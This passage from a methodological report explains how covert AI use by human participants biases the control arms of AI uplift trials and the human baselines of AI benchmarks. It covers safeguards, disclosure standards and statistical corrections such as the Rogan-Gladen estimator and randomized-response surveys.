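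A study that finds a large uplift even though some control participants used AI has probably underestimated the uplift, so its warning about the model still holds. But a study that finds no uplift may have compared AI users with other AI users. Researchers who report that a model adds little risk therefore need better evidence that the control arm complied than researchers who report that it adds a lot.

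### A laboratory trial with blocked devices

Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of novices' practical skills in a biology laboratory. Its 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control group could use only the internet.

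The study supplied the laptops and phones that participants used. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every AI tool the team knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Control participants could read forums and social media but not post. The team also blocked e-mail and messaging apps, which controls could have used to get answers from someone with ChatGPT. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and monitoring software recorded which applications and websites people used.

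Outside the sessions, the trial relied on rules against participants studying the tasks at home and controls using AI for help. Participants spent only about 20 hours a week in the laboratory, so nobody could enforce either rule for most of the eight weeks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI either greatly reducing or greatly increasing success. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

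Other measures suggested that AI may have helped modestly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of controls. The team also ran an unplanned analysis, fitting a model to all five tasks together. It estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the control rate, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

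### What the exit survey could miss

When participants finished or left, the team asked the controls whether they had used any AI tool during the study. Of the 76 controls, 65 answered "never", two said once, two said occasionally (in at most a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. The four who admitted using AI were 5.8% of those who answered. If all seven who gave no answer had also used it, the share would be 14.5% of the whole group.

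Repeating the analysis without the four who admitted using AI changed no conclusion, but it could not account for anyone who lied, as some participants in Xu and Malkin's online survey apparently did. The Active Site question covered any AI use during the study and did not mention the tasks, so it could also have counted harmless use.

Controls had some reasons to cheat. Everyone received four hours of AI training before random assignment, so the controls had just learned to use the tools they then had to avoid. Their belief that AI would have helped them also grew between the second and eighth weeks. But they earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, so cheating on a task probably brought them little money.

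The monitoring software covered only the study's devices, so it could not record a question typed into a personal phone at home. Hong and colleagues also do not report searching the control group's logs for AI use. Such a search would at least have shown whether anyone bypassed the blocks in the laboratory.

With so few successes, a couple of covert AI users in the control arm could change the main estimate. If two of the five successful controls had relied on AI, removing them would leave three successes among 74 people, and the ratio would rise from 0.79 to 1.28. The confidence interval already includes both values, so the trial would remain inconclusive.

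The estimated uplift for growing cells is steadier, but its statistical significance could have depended on a single hidden AI user. If 11 controls had secretly benefited from AI as much as the AI group did, the true uplift would be about 16 percentage points instead of the measured 13.6. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. One fewer success among the controls would have lowered it to about 0.04, so the size of the effect is a better guide than whether it counted as significant.

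### A study that relied on rules and motives

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect than Active Site did when they tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming tasks that required only a computer. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. However, answering questions on a screen suits AI far better than handling cells does, and participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the contrast does not show that cheating hid an effect in the laboratory.

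Controls had to avoid language models and use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The team gave each set of questions a code name to make cheating harder. The platform that supplied the AI group with models also logged every request sent to them, but those logs would have missed a control who opened ChatGPT in another browser tab. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give no estimate of how many controls cheated.

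The main reason given for thinking participants didn't cheat is that they had little motive to. Most people who did the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no reward for good answers. That makes cheating less likely, but money is only one motive. Some tasks could take up to 13 hours, and a bored or frustrated participant might use AI to get through the day. The argument also covers only the ten people who did the written tasks, not the 47 who did the programming ones.

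One of these programming tasks, a long virology exercise, was the only benchmark without a measured uplift. Controls scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made little difference because they had given both groups the key research paper. This is plausible, but hidden AI use among the controls would also reduce the measured uplift, and the platform's logs cannot rule it out.

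The control group's low scores on the written questions limit how much cheating could have occurred. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, controls scored 5.1% and participants with AI scored 27.7%. If controls who secretly used AI did as well as participants who used it openly, they produced at most 18% of the control group's answers, and the share would be that high only if every unaided answer was wrong.

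AI can also help control participants who follow every rule. The ten people who did the written tasks alternated between working with AI and without it. This design removes the effect of differences in ability, but people can still use what they learned from a model in one task when they do the next without AI. This would raise the control scores and make the uplift look smaller.

Participants also found shortcuts that didn't involve AI. A few discovered that questions from two public benchmarks were available in full online. The team stopped collecting data early for one benchmark. For the other, it asked participants not to look at the answers, and again had to trust them to comply.

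### What practitioners say about interference

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. They distinguish two ways AI can reach the control arm. Contamination occurs when a control participant uses a forbidden tool, and spillover occurs when the help comes through other people, for example when someone in the AI group passes on a model's suggestion. Spillover is most likely among people who know each other, such as classmates or colleagues.

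One interviewee expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually cannot get the drug. Paskov and colleagues conclude that the standard remedies from other fields are inadequate in uplift studies. They also describe a trade-off between control and realism. A short, closely supervised experiment keeps the groups separate, but people normally use AI over weeks and around other people, conditions in which both kinds of interference are most likely. The interviews collected experiences rather than measurements, so they cannot show how common either kind is.

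Researchers have to decide what counts as AI before they enforce a ban on it. Programmers had autocomplete long before they had Copilot, a coding assistant, and search engines now include AI-generated answers. Several interviewees said the right comparison depends on the decision the study is meant to inform.

A company that wants to know what a new model adds to those already on the market can let the control arm use the existing ones. It then only has to keep the control arm away from one unreleased model, which is easy. But a series of such studies could mislead, because if every model adds a little to the one before, each study will find a small uplift while the total keeps growing. One interviewee compared this to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Comparing against a control arm with no AI avoids this problem but is the hardest to enforce.

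### Developers who will not work without AI

Software trials face a further difficulty because many developers now depend on AI in their daily work. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the study randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

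The developers recorded their screens, which gave METR a way to check compliance. A recording shows a chatbot on the monitor but not one on a phone, and it helps only if somebody watches it. Cheating is unlikely to explain the slowdown METR measured. If AI slowed developers down, secret use on the forbidden tasks would have slowed those tasks too and made the measured slowdown smaller.

The main problem in a follow-up that began in August 2025 was who took part. METR reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that more developers were refusing to participate because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered.

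Returning developers were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks both are probably too low, because developers can hold back the tasks on which AI helps most without breaking any rule. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take five hours each and the other five take nine, so AI saves 30% of the time overall. If the developer holds back three of the first five, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 21%.

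If people withdraw before random assignment, the two groups remain comparable, but the result applies only to the people and tasks that remain. If they withdraw afterwards because they did not get AI, the control arm loses people who are unwilling to work without it while the treatment arm keeps them, which biases the comparison.

Active Site's trial shows no sign of this second problem. Twelve people in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm fell short of the attendance requirement, so going without AI does not seem to have driven people away. But the trial excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment, and some of those people may have been keen AI users.

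### Choosing the safeguards

The practitioners suggested several ways to keep AI out of a control arm, and the trials above used most of them. Each has a cost and leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised site | Space and staff; excludes people who cannot travel or attend for long | Whatever participants do after they leave |
| Managed devices and network blocks | Buying the devices and updating the blocks as new tools appear | Personal phones and AI tools missing from the list |
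| Screen recordings and logs | Reviewers' time and participants' privacy | Other devices, and AI advice that someone memorised earlier |
| Separate rooms or schedules for the two groups | More space or a longer study | Conversations outside the study |
| Pay that does not depend on results | Participants may make less effort | Boredom, pride and other motives |
| Amnesty survey after the study | Very little money, but weaker deterrence if participants expect it | People who lie or do not answer |

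For a task that takes an afternoon, a supervised room with managed computers and no personal phones closes most of these gaps. The room is worth the expense when a finding of "no uplift" could lead a company to release a model with weaker safeguards. For a study that lasts weeks, there is no affordable way to supervise participants in the evenings. The best option is to combine on-site sessions with a survey, and to choose tasks on which a few minutes of advice at home would help as little as possible.

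Pay is the most awkward choice, because a bonus for success encourages participants to try hard but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. A study of misuse needs that effort, since someone who wants to build a weapon is highly motivated. Paskov and colleagues note that contamination matters less when participants have no strong incentive to perform. A team that needs bonuses should spend more on supervision, and one that cannot supervise should pay a flat rate and accept less effort.

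An amnesty lets participants admit breaking the rules without a penalty, and lets researchers exclude their data. It will probably work best after everyone has received full pay, because participants then have no money to lose. If they hear about the amnesty at the start, some may take it as permission to break the rules.

Excluding controls who confess to using AI can also bias the result, because people who cheat may differ from those who do not. Suppose 30 of 100 controls would succeed without AI and 50 would succeed with it. Ten of the 70 who would have failed use AI secretly, and five of them succeed. If all ten stay in the data, the control arm scores 35%, and the uplift appears to be 15 percentage points instead of 20. If the researchers remove them, the arm scores 30 out of 90, or 33%, and the uplift appears to be 17 points, which is closer to the true figure but still too low.

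For this reason, Hong and colleagues kept everyone in their randomly assigned groups for the main analysis, and excluded the four AI users only as a check. This is safer than moving a participant to the other group, as *Echoes of AI* did, because people who choose to use AI are not a random sample.

Researchers can also test their safeguards before the study begins by asking a few people who are not taking part to use AI on a practice task without being noticed, much as Smerdon assigned cheaters in his chess tournament. If most of them succeed, clean logs from the real study will be very weak evidence that the control arm did not use AI.

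### What authors should disclose

Readers can judge a control arm only if researchers report how well it complied, and existing standards are inconsistent about requiring this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly a checklist for tests of AI models alone, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. When a report compares a model with people, the checklist requires it to describe who they were, how they performed, and how the researchers recruited them and elicited their performance, but no item covers whether they secretly used AI.

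Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT 2025, the latest version of the guidelines for reporting randomised trials in medicine. It is more useful on this point because it covers what the control group actually received and how well participants kept to it. Paskov and colleagues call for clearer conventions on control conditions but do not offer a standard of their own. One of their interviewees complained that AI companies' reports often omit even whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

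A useful report would list the forbidden tools and explain where enforcement stopped, for example at the laboratory door. It would give the number of control participants caught using AI, the number who admitted it and the number who did not answer, and recalculate the main result without the known users. Hong and colleagues provide nearly all of this, but not a check of the logs. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap in their monitoring but give no numbers.

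AI companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details of a study on biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that they show such details to an independent body and publish that body's statement. They do not need to withhold the share of control participants who used ChatGPT, since that figure would not help anyone build a weapon.

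## Collecting human baselines from people who can reach AI

Researchers use human baselines to say whether an AI system is below, at or above human level. Some recruit crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 people through Prolific to answer questions about images. Others hire experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biological skills relevant to biosecurity, paid biologists $200 for each task they finished. Others use contest results. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranks AI systems against 29 teams from a ten-day data-science competition.

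### How hidden help moves the baseline

Suppose unaided people score 60% on a test, people with AI score 90%, and 30% of the participants secretly use AI. The recorded baseline is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%

A system that scores 65% does better than unaided people, but the researchers will place it below human level. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because a larger sample would only make the estimate of the inflated 69% baseline more precise.

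If h is people's average score without AI, a is their average score with it, and c is the share who secretly use it, the recorded baseline is h + c × (a − h). Secret AI use therefore moves the baseline towards a, which can be lower than h. If people score 90% alone and 60% when they trust a weak model, and 30% of them secretly use it, the baseline falls to 81% and a system that scores 85% looks superhuman. This can happen on image tasks, where many models still do worse than people. On tests where AI does help, a system that beats the contaminated baseline would also have beaten a clean one, so only a finding of "below human level" is in doubt.

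Forbidden help can distort a baseline more when the baseline is the best attempt rather than the average. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt. If 10% of attempts had forbidden help, 19% of tasks with two attempts would include at least one assisted attempt, and that attempt would often be the best.

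A nine-point error is about as large as the effect of other testing choices that researchers rarely describe. Kang and colleagues' participants answered 67% of questions correctly after seeing the image for 80 milliseconds, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models outscored people in the first condition, but only six did in the second. Of the 101 benchmark reports Kang and colleagues checked, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants.

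Kang and colleagues recommend the slower condition as the standard, but it is more open to cheating because the image stays on the screen long enough to photograph. Cheating probably doesn't explain their result, since 20 people who took the test in person, with a webcam recording their gaze, also did best in this condition.

### When the baseline is a time

METR expresses an AI system's ability as a time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. If hidden AI use shortens people's times, it also shortens the time horizon of every system tested on the same tasks.

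METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives AI users extra weight because they succeed more often. Suppose a task takes 10 hours without AI and five with it, and 40% of unaided people succeed compared with 80% of AI users. If 20% of participants use AI, they account for a third of the successes. The recorded time is then 10^(2/3) × 5^(1/3), or about 7.9 hours. If every task were affected equally, a system with a true horizon of 10 hours would also be recorded at about 7.9 hours.

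That error is modest compared with the other uncertainties in this measurement. METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations by one of its developers, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%. Most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of human baselines, so hidden AI use cannot shorten those times directly. But a wide confidence interval doesn't account for an error that shifts every system's result in the same direction. If people cheated mainly on the longer tasks that do have baselines, recent progress would also look slower than it was.

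METR openly allowed AI on one group of tasks, eight-hour machine-learning research problems. Because the time was fixed, the help could only raise the score a system had to reach, which also makes the system look weaker.

AI does not always save time. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. In METR's trial in early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down. A fast time is therefore a poor test for cheating, and hidden AI use could even make some tasks look longer.

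### How many participants use AI

An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. It based the estimate on keystroke records and a program that recognises AI text. Summarising suits a chatbot better than most jobs do, so the figure is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

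The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), for which 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories and Prolific records. An AI model then checked whether chats during a study had contributed to the answers. Its judgments matched a human reader's 88% of the time on a sample of 100 submissions.

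ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A small baseline can therefore contain almost no AI-assisted work or a lot of it, depending on whether a heavy user takes part.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true, not which ones, and this method gave an estimate of 14%. Both figures look too low. About 63% of the workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it in a study, the true share would be at least 43%. The people who donated their histories were experienced workers and may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to make self-reports a weak check on a baseline.

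Other researchers look for traces of AI use in the answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answer.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these verified humans failed them. Without this supervised group, they could have mistaken those failures for AI. They kept five tests, including checks for unnatural typing and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

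*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* also looked for automated respondents among 5,200 participants recruited through ten platforms. Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). However, university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific.

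| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT, among weekly users | Prolific 1% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Participants who pasted text or typed too little | Prolific about 9% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | In person 2.4%, Prolific 6%, Qualtrics 20%, Mechanical Turk 41% |
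| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated respondents | Mechanical Turk 11–16%, others at most 1% |

These rates differ partly because they measure different things. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over every kind of study and could not see their donors' use of other chatbots, which three quarters of the donors also used. The keystroke figure comes from three studies and may include text pasted from sources other than AI. The tests for automated respondents can miss a person who asks a chatbot about one hard question.

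Human baselines are probably at greater risk of AI use than the average survey. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in studies that were longer or better paid, and about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. Their data exclude anything longer than two hours, which leaves out most expert baselines. If crowd workers take a hard test for an hour, the share who cheat could exceed 1%.

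### Pay, requests and penalties

Online workers have little to lose by using AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, 60 AI-assisted submissions came from studies that had explicitly banned AI and had reached a payment decision. The researchers running those studies paid for all 60.

Simple countermeasures have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to agree to work without AI, their checks flagged nobody, compared with 8% of a group that wasn't asked. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

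A registered trial should provide better evidence. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, plan to recruit about 4,000 people, most of them on Prolific, for tasks that include probability puzzles, summaries and data labelling. They vary four things at random:

- base pay, which is either high or low
- a bonus, which is absent, low or high
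- technical tools that discourage AI use, which are present or absent
- sanctions, which are either absent or combine a moral appeal with a fine

Workers see the base pay before they sign up, so it can change who takes part. The researchers assign the performance bonus individually, so they can measure how it affects people who have already joined. This effect matters for human baselines because baseline studies often pay bonuses. The team will detect AI use from keystrokes, mouse movements, pasting, time on the page, the text itself and participants' own admissions. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026 and has no results yet.

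### What current benchmarks do

Many benchmarks rely on written rules against using AI. *AwarenessBench* (2026) paid 36 students and engineers $70 each to answer questions for up to five hours, and prohibited chatbots and search engines. It allowed translation software, which now often uses language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of tasks meant to be easy for people, allowed only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and banned even calculators and word counters. Participants had little to gain from breaking these rules because each task took only a minute or two, but a ban is much harder to trust when a task takes hours.

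*ABC-Bench* checked its biologists for AI use by reviewing screenshots taken by Upwork, the freelancing site, and by comparing their submissions with answers from AI models. Like METR's screen recordings, the screenshots can't show whether someone used AI on a phone. As with student essays, a close match with an AI answer is weak evidence of AI use unless the reviewers know how closely honest experts' answers match AI answers. The biologists were also paid $200 per finished task, so anyone who used AI to finish sooner earned more per hour.

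Other benchmarks permit AI and still call the result a human baseline:

- In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task and could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The benchmark's AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks.
- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) told its 424 Prolific participants that they could use AI but must not rely on it exclusively.
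- *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coder as the systems it tested, but banned AI for designing experiments or interpreting results.

It is reasonable to allow AI because many people now work with it. But the *AppSci-Bench* result shows only that a person with AI can beat the agent, and an unaided person might have lost. *TasteVal* comes closer to isolating human judgment by giving both sides the same coder, but its rule is hard to enforce because an expert who is talking to an AI model about code can easily ask it what to try next. *AgentDS Technical Report* also lets contestants use any AI tool, and avoids confusion by describing their results as human-AI collaboration.

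Unaided baselines may also become harder to collect and less representative as more developers refuse to work without AI, a problem METR encountered in its recent trial.

### What the guidance asks for

Calls for better human baselines predate the current worry about cheating. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that researchers should publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score. *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring scheme for benchmarks, gives full marks on this point to any benchmark that reports human performance and explains how it was measured, so even a badly contaminated baseline could get full marks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for the uncertainty of the human score and any important differences from the AI's test.

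*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both recommendations are sensible, but they make it harder to keep AI out. If the system can search the web, people should be able to as well, and search engines now show AI answers. A broad sample of adults is easiest to find through an online panel, where nobody can watch them. Researchers therefore need to list the permitted tools by name instead of promising "the same conditions".

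*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-heavy tasks as the most vulnerable to AI use by participants and supervised settings as safer, and calls for a minimum reporting checklist for online studies. It also raises the question of when AI use should count as a normal part of how people respond. The answer depends on the claim being tested. A company deciding whether to replace its staff should compare the system with staff using their usual tools, including AI. To support a claim that a system reasons better than people, researchers need to compare it with people who reasoned unaided.

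### Why removing suspicious people can backfire

Researchers can drop participants who look like AI users, but this may also remove honest people who are very good at the task. In the keystroke study, flagged participants outscored the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a researcher might treat very high scores as suspicious. Any detector that responds to accuracy, speed or polished writing does much the same.

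Suppose 1,000 people take a test on which unaided scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Thirty of them secretly use AI and average 75, with the same spread. The recorded baseline is about 60.5, close to the true 60. If the researchers remove everyone above 75, they lose 15 AI users and 65 honest people, and the baseline drops to 58.7. A system that scores 59 would then appear above human level.

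With 100 AI users instead of 30, the same rule changes the baseline from 61.5 to 59.1, so it goes from being too high to being too low, but by a smaller amount. Cleaning the data by performance therefore does the most harm when cheating is rare, as it seems to be in most Prolific studies.

Removing suspected AI users can raise a human baseline rather than lower it, because some of them perform worse than other participants. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a comprehension check that chatbots answered easily, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and carelessly clicked through the rest.

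Even with perfect detection, excluding people who used AI would bias the baseline if they turned to it because they were stuck. The people left would be those who found the task easier, so the task would look shorter than it is. Suppose ten experts attempt a task, and six finish in five hours without help. The other four use AI but would have needed ten hours without it. If the researchers drop those four, they record five hours, although the geometric mean for all ten working unaided would have been 6.6 hours.

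### Comparing people with themselves

Chess anti-cheating methods reduce the first of these problems by comparing each player's performance with their own rating. Baseline participants have no rating, but researchers could create a rough one by giving each person a short set of similar tasks under supervision, in person or on camera. They could then flag people who do much better unsupervised than that rating predicts.

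Suppose scores on both the calibration tasks and the main test average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Someone who scores 80 on the supervised calibration tasks should score about 76 on the main test, and someone who scores 50 should score about 52, each with a standard deviation of 6. If both score 78 on the main test, their z-scores are 0.3 and 4.3. Compared with the whole group, both would have a z-score of 1.8.

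The calibration tasks have to predict the main test well. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the second person's z-score would be only 2.7. Participants also need a reason, such as a bonus, to try hard on the supervised tasks. Otherwise, an honest person who was bored during them will look like a cheat on the main test. An outdated chess rating creates the same problem, and so can practice between the two tests. Help on only a few questions may still go unnoticed.

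Research on survey cheating suggests that supervised reference data can improve detection. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents imitate real respondents throughout a survey. The best existing text detectors ranked an agent as more suspicious than a human only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing each respondent's habits, such as how much the length of their answers varied, with those of five known humans raised this rate to 75%. The rate fell to 69% when two of the five were secretly AI, and known humans from a different survey also worked less well. Calibration tasks compare people with themselves rather than with one another, but they must also be free of AI and closely resemble the real test.

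Calibration is worth the trouble when the main test is long or has many participants. If only a dozen experts spend an afternoon on it, supervising the whole test is simpler. In either case, researchers should set the exclusion rule before seeing the scores, and publish the baseline both with and without the people they flagged. If the AI system's score falls between those two figures, researchers should not claim that the system is above or below human level.

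## Estimating hidden AI use and correcting the result

Researchers can often correct a trial or a human baseline without identifying which participants used AI, because they need to know only what share did. They can estimate that share even with a detector too unreliable to justify accusing anyone, as long as they know its error rates.

### From flags to a rate

A detector flags some of the people who used AI and, by mistake, some of those who didn't:

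flagged rate = true rate × detection power + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection power − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays and it flags 80 of them, or 8%. If the detector flags 70% of essays written with AI and 2% of those written without it, the estimated rate of AI use is (8 − 2) / (70 − 2), or about 8.8%. About 18 of the 80 flagged essays were written without AI, but the university doesn't need to know which ones to estimate the rate.

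If the two error rates are known exactly, chance variation gives a 95% range of about 6.3% to 11.3%. If the university measured them on 100 AI essays and 100 human ones, the range widens to about 4% to 13%, mostly because 100 human essays are too few to measure a 2% false positive rate accurately.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this rate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which an earlier study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

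A more serious error arises when the error rates come from a different population. Suppose the university copied its 70% and 2% from tests on other students' work. If the detector performs differently on its own students, the same 8% of flags can mean very different things:

| Actual power | Actual false positive rate | Actual share who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 70% | 6% | 3.1% |
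| 70% | 8% | 0% |
| 20% | 2% | 33% |

The second and third rows could describe a subject in which students' own writing resembles AI text, and the last row could describe a cohort in which many students use a humanizer. The university would still report 8.8% in each case.

If the detector flags only 1% of essays, the estimate is −1.5%, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumed figures must be wrong or the low count must be due to chance. But most wrong error rates produce a believable estimate. The university can measure the detector's false positive rate by running it on essays written for the same course before ChatGPT. To measure power, it can run the detector on essays by volunteers asked to use AI and try to hide it. To compare two groups, such as native and non-native writers, it needs separate error rates for each.

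### The AI-written share of a body of text

A single word can serve as a weak detector. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) reports that the word "notably" is about 60 times as likely to appear in scientific abstracts rephrased by an AI model as in the originals. Suppose it occurs in 0.1% of human sentences and 6% of AI sentences. If it occurs in 0.69% of the sentences in a new collection, the same formula gives an AI share of (0.69 − 0.1) / (6 − 0.1), or 10%. The word is almost no help in classifying any one sentence, but the estimate from a collection of 100,000 sentences would be quite precise.

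Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used every adjective instead of one word. They gave an AI model the instructions that human peer reviewers receive and had it review scientific papers. They then measured how often each adjective occurred in human and in AI sentences. With these frequencies, they could calculate how probable any sentence was if a human wrote it (P) and if AI wrote it (Q). In a collection where a share α of the sentences comes from AI, the probability of a sentence is

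(1 − α) × P + α × Q

The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable. Liang and colleagues checked the method on artificial mixtures with a known AI share, then applied it to reviews for four AI conferences. They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. They found no significant sign of AI in reviews for the *Nature* journals.

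These percentages are shares of sentences, not of people. A share of 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten used AI for everything or that every reviewer used it for a tenth of the text. Someone correcting a trial's result needs to know how many people had help, which can't be determined with this method.

The estimate also depends heavily on the human texts used for comparison. Wu and Yao applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, when the answer should have been close to zero. With one set of reference texts for all countries and fields, the average estimate was 4.4%. Estimates were below 1% in mathematics and physics but reached 17% in economics and management, and in the arts, humanities and education. Using reference texts from the same country and field reduced the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points, but the average stayed at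 4 to 5%.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), which uses the same method, cites earlier tests with errors below 3.5%. Wu and Yao's results for economics show that errors can be much larger when the reference texts come from elsewhere. An exam board that finds 5% AI text in this year's scripts should therefore run the method on scripts from 2021 before concluding that anyone used AI.

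### Asking without exposing anyone

Tests of text can't detect AI help with a multiple-choice question or a laboratory task, so researchers may have to ask participants whether they used it. The survey of German chess players protected respondents by letting chance decide some of the answers. Doping researchers have used a version in which nobody is told to give a false "yes". *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording shown to athletes at two competitions in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that date fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, they said whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they said whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months.

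Only the athlete knows which question the answer refers to. About a third of athletes get the birthday question, and about half of those say yes, so

share who say yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × doping rate

If 40% say yes, the estimated doping rate is 35%. By this method, 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Drug tests at the same events were positive for only 0.5% and 3.6%, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

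A second survey at both events gave much lower figures. Athletes read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) used their answers to estimate doping rates of 21.2% and 10.6%. It also estimated that 32% of the athletes at the World Championships had not followed the instructions.

Ulrich and colleagues reply that athletes had to count in their heads and probably missed some true statements. After adjusting for this, they found that the same answers implied doping rates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%. Their best evidence is a question about food supplements at the Pan-Arab Games. The counting method gave an estimate of 8.6% of athletes taking them, while the birthday method gave about 70%, in line with other research. Ulrich and colleagues were defending their own earlier estimates, and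 Petróczi had introduced the counting method, but the supplement result is hard to reconcile with the lower doping estimates. It is still safer to conclude only that doping was far more common than positive tests, without relying on either team's percentage.

A survey about AI use could include a similar check by using the same protected format to ask about something the researchers already know from their logs. If the answers don't reproduce the known figure, the estimate of AI use is probably wrong too.

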